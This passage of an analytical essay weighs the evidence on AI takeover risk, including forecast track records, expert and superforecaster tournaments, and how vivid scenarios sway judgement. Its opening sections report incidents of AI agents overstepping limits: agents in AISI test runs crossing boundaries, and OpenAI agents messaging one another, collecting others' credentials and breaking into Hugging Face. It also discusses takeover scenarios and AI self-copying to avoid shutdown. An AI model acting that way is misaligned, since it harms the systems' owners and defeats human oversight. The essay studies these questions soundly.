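Barnett and colleagues can point out in reply that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, see anything sinister. The incidents are a poor guide to how common such behaviour is. Agents overstepped the limits in 8 per cent of AISI's 122 runs, but those runs were hacking challenges with some of the safeguards off. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were 6 per cent of them, and most had tasks that no model had ever solved. News reports add to the distortion because journalists rarely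 write about agents that do routine tasks correctly, such as booking a hotel.

Selection also hides incidents, because people hear only about those that somebody detects and discloses. OpenAI's agents left their first messages for one another on 12 May, about ten weeks before the company disclosed the attack. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), but the institute didn't detect them until the 28th. It then contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. Both organisations study dangerous AI and have monitoring that most companies lack.

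Suppose people give agents 100 million jobs in a month, and an agent breaks into something it shouldn't in one job in a million. That makes 100 break-ins. If people notice one in twenty, they will hear of five, and almost everyone will find that agents do as they are told. These numbers are invented, and the true rate could be far lower, but people can't tell a rate of one in a million from zero through daily experience.

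Users also mainly see the result of a job. An agent that used somebody else's password to finish a report would hand over the same report as one that had asked permission. Everyday use is therefore good evidence that ordinary requests seldom lead to obvious harm, but much weaker evidence about what agents do while working, particularly on long or impossible jobs where nobody reads the logs.

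## Scored forecasts and expert surveys

Incidents show what a few AI systems have already done, but takeover stories are mostly about systems that don't exist yet. The people who wrote these stories and their critics have also made predictions for specific dates, and many of those dates had passed by late 2026.

### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its story's account of 2025 with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, the group calculated a pace, which was 1 if reality had moved as fast as the story and 0.5 if half as fast. Averaging the results by category gave about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75 per cent. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it thought would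 count for too much in an individual average.

In July 2026 the group put the pace at about 75 per cent, and in August an update from the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the rise may come from the group leaving out some older predictions in August, including the story's poor forecasts of benchmark scores for mid-2025.

Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* came true. It had the leading company's revenue running at $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. *AI 2027* also said that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants in 2025 but few people would use them, while less visible coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. The group judges that this is roughly what happened.

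The story did much worse on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software bugs. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The story's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", also looks wrong. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritises acquiring computing power. The group says it would probably have heard by now if this had happened.

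The plot depends most on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, because this feedback makes the story's takeoff so abrupt. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. After publication, METR released a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project now thinks uplift in late 2025 was only about as high as it had previously believed it was at the start of that year. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said uplift scored badly mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level, not because growth had been slow. Nobody can measure uplift well. For coding alone, the evidence the group cited in August ranged from a factor of 1.04, in a later METR study, to 4, in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

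The group also uses the pace to adjust its dates. At 75 per cent of the predicted speed, the 1.75 years between the story's publication and the start of 2027 become

1.75 / 0.75 ≈ 2.3 years.

An "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, would then arrive in mid-2027. At 65 per cent, it would arrive at the end of 2027.

If it doesn't, the authors won't simply have been wrong, because 2027 was only their most likely year. Someone can give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median forecast of 2030 for a slightly stronger kind of AI programmer. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a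 detailed one can be.

The August update made the forecasts harder to grade in one respect. They now describe what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is a reasonable thing to forecast, but a missed date will no longer count against the forecasters if governments or companies slow the work down.

Kokotajlo also published an earlier year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he had expected, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not appear. Alexander helped write the forecast he was introducing, so he is not a neutral judge,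 but the successes are still impressive for 2021.

### What the grades leave untested

Nearly all the graded predictions are about capability and investment. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

The early chapters predict only mild misbehaviour. Agent-1 flatters researchers and lies in some rigged demonstrations, and by 2025 ordinary users no longer encounter anything as extreme as the Bing chatbot's outbursts of 2023. The group lists Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample, though users had partly provoked it. If it counts, the story was too optimistic about misbehaviour, and it may also have been too optimistic about security. In the story, OpenBrain can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees by mid-2026. The group doubts that OpenAI and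 Anthropic can be called that secure when they aren't secure against their own agents.

Suppose two people both expect AI to improve quickly, but one expects a takeover and the other expects developers to stay in control. Both would have predicted that AI companies would earn a lot of money in 2025, so the $20 billion should not change either's estimate of how likely a takeover is. Barnett and colleagues are like the second person, since their company, Mechanize, is in the business of automating work with AI. Even benchmark scores may not distinguish their forecasts from Lifland's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that Lifland and Mechanize differ crucially over how much a benchmark score reveals about how close human-level AI is.

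The grades are evidence against the view that even the early chapters were fantasy. Events have followed those chapters at perhaps three-quarters of the predicted pace, which makes it harder to dismiss the later chapters solely on the grounds that AI won't become that capable.

### The sceptics' record

In his open letter, Alexander says Pinker has doubted at every stage since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that language models would become much more intelligent than they already were. In 2022 they disagreed about simple arithmetic. GPT-2 had failed when Marcus asked it how many trophies would be on a table if someone put two there and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered the question correctly.

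In 2023 Pinker also described asking ChatGPT whether a woman named Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. It did not give a definite answer. He said of the technology's future, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By METR's measure, the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially since then. But Pinker did not specify a measure, so he could choose another on which his forecast did better.

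Alexander picked these quotations to embarrass an opponent, and they combine descriptions with predictions, which should be scored separately. Pinker and Marcus described real failures accurately but were wrong to expect larger models to keep failing in the same way. Marcus's partial defence is that developers fix the published examples while new mistakes of the same kind keep appearing.

LeCun made a bolder prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He thought that no text explains that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. By 2023 OpenAI's models answered correctly when asked what happens to the object. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't show understanding, but then nothing a model wrote could disprove his claim. Critics object when takeover theorists defend their claims in this way.

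The sceptics have made correct forecasts too. In March 2024 Marcus predicted that the year would bring either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no reliable way to stop models making up false statements. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and models still make things up. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of scored forecasts, also includes many wrong forecasts by enthusiasts. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would in 2025 solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. The collection rates the first forecast "mostly false" and the second "false".

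Some sceptics now publish forecasts that can be checked later. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blogger who considers *AI 2027* "way off" predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself, and that "nothing particularly scary" will have happened beyond the hype of 2025. Scoring the second prediction requires judgement. Some readers would say it failed in July 2026, when hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, while others would call that an ordinary security failure.

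If a sceptic has forecast AI capabilities poorly, that is a reason to distrust their claim that AI will never be able to do what the takeover stories require. It is only weak evidence about whether a very capable AI would want to take over. Pinker's argument that intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate could be right even if he had misjudged the capabilities of every model since GPT-2.

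### What Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw

Barnett and colleagues seem right that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models. For most of MIRI's history, its researchers worked on the mathematics of idealised agents and said little about networks trained on text. Few other people foresaw chatbots either, but Yudkowsky and Soares are unusual in claiming to know how this technology will end.

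Their charge about friendly behaviour is less clear, because they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to make a prediction rather than of making a false one. Defenders reply that an AI can know what people value without caring about it. Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, drew this distinction in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, so defenders did not invent it to explain away ChatGPT. A chatbot that discusses ethics sensibly is consistent with their view, but also with the view that developers have made it care.

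Yudkowsky's dated predictions have a mixed record. Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the parody about supersized machines, collected some of the failures in 2022. Around 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity. He has since disowned much of what he wrote then. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. That hasn't happened so far. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading American companies are within about two months of one another, a smaller gap than the three to nine months in its own story.

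He did better on mathematics. In November 2021 he gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano settled on 8 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted both men equally on this question should then have given Yudkowsky's view a probability of

16 / (16 + 8) ≈ 67 per cent.

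This is modest support from a single event, and it concerns how abruptly AI improves, not what goals it will have. It also shows that a forecaster's record can look better or worse depending on the rival. Yudkowsky looks good beside people who thought AI would remain a collection of tools or would not arrive this century. So far, little in the record favors either him or people who also expected powerful agents but thought developers would keep control of them.

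### Experts against superforecasters

The largest attempt to compare forecasts of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts in fields such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They made forecasts alone before discussing them in groups, and FRI paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other people's forecasts.

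FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. A takeover like the one in Christiano's story could leave billions of people alive, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of takeover.

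Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think that four months of discussion should have brought people who were weighing the evidence carefully closer to agreement. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when no outcome would show them to be wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. In comments on the announcement, some participants give a simpler explanation. They were writing to mostly anonymous strangers, and one participant usually waited more than a week for feedback.

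The experts were also not a representative group. About 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Asking a wider range of experts creates a different problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to learn them.

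In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI has since scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are known. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
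| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. Both also expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

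FRI found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk. We therefore can't conclude from the superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmarks that their 0.38 per cent estimate for extinction is too low, or from their good general record that it is right. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

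### Could an event before 2030 settle it?

FRI's next study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for the source of their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. People in effective altruism, including staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, suggested the experts who made up the concerned group.

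At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Sceptics had also spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants 31.

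The participants then searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. But the participants' estimates implied that the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair.

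By the participants' own estimates, most of this dispute will outlast 2030, partly because they disagree about timing. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, compared with 40 per cent in the concerned group.

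The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and wanted real demonstrations of danger. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum considers it a very bad sign when a long argument cannot persuade people chosen for their record of good predictions. The point would be stronger if that record covered similar events. Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and as a group they gave only a 2.3 per cent chance to the Olympiad result.

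The sceptics' highest-ranked cruxes included demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. They chose these cruxes three years before OpenAI's agents collected other people's credentials and broke into Hugging Face. That attack may not meet the exact terms of any question in the study, but FRI could learn a lot by asking the same 11 people whether it has changed their estimates.

### Do the probabilities mean anything?

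Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and jokes that this makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The election probability has much better support, because prediction markets have priced many elections and people can check how often candidates given a 20 per cent chance win. No comparable record exists for checking estimates of extinction by AI.

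Narayanan and Kapoor turned this into a general argument in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting fires in similar houses, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's skill on ordinary questions doesn't carry over to very unlikely events, where mistakes hardly affect the score.

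Such mistakes are hard to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and the true chance of each is 0.1 per cent. The probability that none of them happens is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90 per cent. If the forecaster were right, it would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. So if none happened, that would be only weak evidence that the forecaster had exaggerated every risk tenfold.

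The wording of a question can matter even more. When FRI asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are probably less suggestible, but a commenter on the announcement points out that even a much smaller effect could change their figures a lot.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further in her book *Prophecy*, where she compares several such forecasts and concludes that they are "all over the place because we are clueless" (quoted in The Irish Times, 2026). She also thinks that people who panic over them may hand power to those who promise safety. Yet she writes that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. She therefore seems to think we know something about the risk, since she finds an estimate below 1 per cent more believable than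 one of 30 per cent.

The usual reply is that governments have to decide something, and any decision implies that the risk is above or below some level. For example, a precaution that would halve the risk is worth its cost if half the risk, multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe, is greater than that cost. The next table applies this rule to the medians from FRI's two studies, using invented costs. The two studies defined the catastrophe slightly differently.

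| Estimated risk by 2100 | Precaution costs 1/10,000 of the loss | Costs 1/1,000 | Costs 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | Worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 3% (experts) | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 20% (concerned group) | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |

Someone who rejects all of these numbers and also rejects the cheapest precaution is in effect estimating that the risk is below 0.02 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, like the one in the first column. The quality of the estimate matters most for the policy in the last column, a treaty to stop AI progress. Such a treaty would give up or delay any benefits of the technology, so people who want one need much better support for a high probability than people who want companies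 to test their models.

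## Science fiction, vivid detail and how stories sway judgement

Estimates of takeover risk depend on personal judgement, which stories can influence. Critics who call an AI takeover science fiction may mean that the idea comes from novels and films, or that the story form makes people more confident than the evidence warrants. The idea's origin is weak evidence about whether a takeover will happen, but researchers can test whether the story form makes people overconfident.

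### What the idea owes to fiction

The idea of an AI takeover does owe something to science fiction, and some of the first scientists to discuss it acknowledged this. Philip Ball's essay in Prospect counts Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which has a chapter on machines that might evolve to surpass people, among the early takeover stories. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mentioned the novel in a 1951 talk when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", remarked that people rarely discussed it outside science fiction.

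An idea doesn't become more credible by appearing in a novel. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in 1914, and the physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But Wells also wrote about a time machine, and Szilard's reasons for believing in the bomb came from physics.

Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence. He complained that people who start a discussion of AI with the Terminator films end up asking how far reality will differ from the films, even though they have no reason to start there. By the same standard, the Sable story can't be a reason to agree with him and Soares.

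Fiction about AI also contains much more than takeovers. In *The automaton chronicles*, Cave and Dihal (2018) go back to the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help him at his forge. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted the hopes they found into four kinds, each paired with a matching fear. People hope that AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will rise up against them. They hope for a life free of work, but fear that this would make them redundant. They also hope for much longer lives. If appearing in such works discredited an idea, it would discredit AI companies' promises of longer lives and less work as well as warnings of an AI takeover.

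Sable and Agent-4 are not very close to the usual robots of fiction either. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, a computational study, distinguishes human-like AIs from machine-like ones. The human-like ones, such as the workers in *RUR*, tend to stand for people from other cultures or for slaves. The machine-like ones run out of control but are typically inflexible and not very intelligent, whereas Agent-4 is dangerous because it is intelligent and patient. HAL 9000 is a closer match, so fiction may still have influenced the scenarios' authors, but they did not simply copy its stock characters.

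### Why detail persuades

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiments on detail and probability in 1983. In one, they described a woman called Linda, who was single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second answer, which can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. They called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

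Some psychologists think that many participants understood the question differently from how the researchers intended. Someone who sees the two answers together may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or take "likely" to mean that the description fits. Another experiment in the 1983 paper avoids the first problem, because each participant saw only one version. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters and planners about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. Adding the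 invasion made a suspension seem about three times as likely, although it excluded suspensions with any other cause.

A takeover story gives its readers many such causes. Readers who doubt that a government would hand its factories to an AI may find it easier to believe after reading about the Chinese competitor, the worried president and the 6–4 vote. Each detail supplies a reason for the next event but makes the whole story less likely to come true exactly as written. In another 2007 essay, "Burdensome Details", Yudkowsky advised readers to require separate evidence for each added detail. Alexander applied the same standard when he objected to the trick that makes Sable suddenly smarter.

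Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. John Carroll reported in 1978 that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a real patient's case history and asked them to explain why the patient later did something, such as commit suicide. Participants still rated the event they had explained as more likely after the researchers revealed that they had made it up and did not know what the patient had really done.

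The effect can also go the other way. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease supposedly spreading on their campus. Imagining having the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. This gives Yudkowsky and Soares some justification for telling a story, because people may underrate the danger of AI when they can't picture how a program on a server could hurt anyone. The experiments show that how easily people can imagine something is a poor guide to how likely it is, whether they are reading a thriller or dismissing a danger they can't picture.

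Labelling a story as fiction may not stop it from swaying readers. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that readers who were more absorbed in a story about a murder in a shopping mall held beliefs closer to those the story implied, whether the researchers had presented it as fact or as fiction. Considering alternatives seems to work better. In experiments published in 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people who had explained one outcome became less biased towards it after explaining another plausible one.

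The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* may weaken a reader's belief that humans will lose control. But AI becomes superintelligent within a few years in both endings, so readers never have to imagine progress stalling for a decade. The slowdown ending therefore does nothing to counter the story's effect on how soon they expect superintelligence.

### Marcus on *AI 2027*

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus applies this kind of criticism in detail. He calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science", compares it to Michael Crichton's novels, and argues that its narrative techniques persuade readers more than its forecasting does. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify these techniques.

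One technique is to leave out how something works. Agent-2 improves because data centres full of its copies produce artificial training data "day and night". Marcus objects that developers can check artificial data in mathematics and programming, but not on questions such as how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go. Another is to change the subject from engineering to politics. Readers learn of Agent-3 partly through a briefing to the president, which makes it seem real without explaining how anyone built it. Marcus also notices that the language describing the AIs starts out fairly neutral and becomes more emotional and more human. He finds the appendix on timelines thoughtful, but points out that only one of its three forecasts gave even a 50 per cent chance of superhuman coding by 2027.

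Marcus is right about the style, since the team had Alexander rewrite the text to make it more engaging. He is less convincing when he guesses that they started from "one particular nightmare" and tried to make it vivid. By their own account, they wrote the story forwards, one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, and then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. This is a more careful method than the one Marcus describes, but it doesn't show that the plot is likely, since people who spend months imagining a future may come to believe in it too.

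*AI 2027* compares itself to the games American military planners play about a war over Taiwan. Playing the game makes planners notice questions and connections that a general discussion would miss, even though nobody expects the war to follow it. Writing a scenario also requires saying what happens next, which gives others a specific claim to disagree with. In his essay, for example, Marcus could object to the artificial training data because *AI 2027* had committed to a method.

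Programmable Mutter's *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* accepts that thought experiments can help people think about the unknown, but calls them "moderately disciplined guesswork" and warns against reshaping the world around them. It also claims that people can't make even hedged predictions about AI's future, which seems too strong given the track record of *AI 2027*'s early chapters. The warning applies much better to the later chapters.

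### Long chains and many routes

Marcus also puts a number on the story. He supposes that it needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a 5 per cent chance, assumes for simplicity that they are independent, and multiplies:

0.05<sup>8</sup> ≈ 3.9 × 10<sup>−11</sup>,

or about one chance in 26 billion. He considers 5 per cent generous and concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

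A story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. Readers who find each step believable may overlook this and find the whole story believable too.

Defenders reply that a takeover does not need one particular story to come true. If there are five independent routes to it and each has only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

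1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41 per cent.

Both calculations are correct. The first gives the chance that events will follow a particular plot, and the second gives the chance that they will reach the same ending by any path. Marcus's tiny number is for a future in which, within a decade, human-like pets have replaced humanity in the way *AI 2027* describes. Even if his figures were right, we could infer little from them about the chance of a takeover by some other path.

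Both calculations also assume independence, which is rarely realistic. The next table shows how much this matters. In its middle row, the ten steps all depend on whether AI progress is easy or hard, with equal chances of each. Each step has a 95 per cent chance of happening if progress is easy and 65 per cent if it is hard, so its overall chance is still 80 per cent. The five routes all require an AI with lasting goals that nobody intended. There is a 20 per cent chance of such an AI, and each route then has a 50 per cent chance of working, so its overall chance is still 10 per cent.

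| Relation between the steps or routes | All ten steps happen | At least one of five routes succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 41% |
| Partly dependent on a shared cause | 31% | 19% |
| All happen or none does | 80% | 10% |

Steps that share a cause tend to happen together, so critics who multiply their probabilities as if they were independent tend to underestimate how likely the whole story is. Defenders who make the same assumption about alternative routes to takeover tend to overestimate the danger, because routes that share a cause also tend to fail together. The steps in *AI 2027* clearly share causes, since a world that has already built Agent-3 is much more likely to build Agent-4. If Marcus's first step had a 5 per cent chance and each of the other seven had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the result would be about 0.4 per cent, which is still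 small but about 100 million times his figure.

The statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver made a similar mistake in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and estimated his overall chance at 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination, though one result doesn't refute a 2 per cent forecast. The problem is that a candidate who has survived the first three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances in the later ones should go up. Yudkowsky used this example in 2016 to warn against what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He added that a writer can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and ignoring other ways it could happen.

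An early step in the story can also make later ones less likely. For example, an AI's early misbehaviour might frighten people into taking precautions. Christiano's gradual story partly avoids this problem, since it contains no single event that would alarm everyone.

People who count routes can make the mirror image of Silver's mistake. Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring political forecasts, asked experts to divide possible futures into more and more detailed scenarios. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than 100 per cent, because each new scenario seemed plausible once they had thought about it. For the same reason, five sketched routes to takeover might each seem to deserve 10 per cent. If each actually deserved 0.1 per cent, their total would be only about 0.5 per cent.

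The routes also have to lead to the same outcome. *Extinction of the human species* lists three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe. People could use it to fight more destructive wars, it could speed up dangerous science faster than people can govern it, or people could lose control of an advanced system. All three are reasons to worry about AI, but only the last is a takeover, so the other two can't make a takeover more likely.

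### The style of academic papers

Takeover arguments also appear in academic journals. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases for peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found 188 after removing duplicates and analysed the 81 that met their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

Bareis and colleagues found that many papers compare machines with people as though the two were competitors, and that a sizeable share define dangerous AI by traits such as consciousness or sentience. Almost none discuss the chips, money, institutions and politics that such an AI would depend on. Calculated probabilities are very common, and Bareis and colleagues think they make guesses look objective. They conclude that the feared futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

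The review supports the charge of anthropomorphism against part of the academic literature. It is weaker evidence against the best-known takeover stories, because its search excluded books and blogs, where most of those stories appeared. Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments do not require a machine to be conscious. Bareis and colleagues also describe most of their findings with words such as "many" and "very widespread", so a reader can't tell whether a fault affects 30 of the 81 papers or 60. A paper that ignores chip supplies has a gap in its argument, but the gap doesn't show that its conclusion is implausible.

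*AI 2027* discusses chip supplies, export controls, power and politics at length. Bareis and colleagues want more of this kind of detail, while Marcus thinks detail makes the story too persuasive. Both can be right, because details have different effects. The number of chips in a data centre limits what the AIs in the story can do, and a critic can check it, whereas the president's thoughts about disloyal politicians mainly make the scene feel real.

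Numbers can create false confidence in sceptical writing too. Marcus gives his probability to four significant figures, although he calculated it from a 5 per cent figure that he made up.

### Do the stories distract from present harms?

Critics often complain that stories about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, makes this charge in the subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), where he calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance".

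Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test this complaint. Some read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

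The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which did fit the complaint. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

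So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people less able to worry about other things. But a few headlines are much less absorbing than a long story, and the researchers did not test whether the effects lasted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments also don't show whether such stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are limited in a way that worry may not be.

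There is less evidence about institutions. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a 2023 speech. The EU nevertheless adopted a law the next year with detailed rules on present uses such as hiring and biometric surveillance. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Marcus makes a version of the investment claim when he says that *AI 2027* works as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic and speeds up the race it warns about. He may be right, but he offers no evidence that it brought the companies any money.

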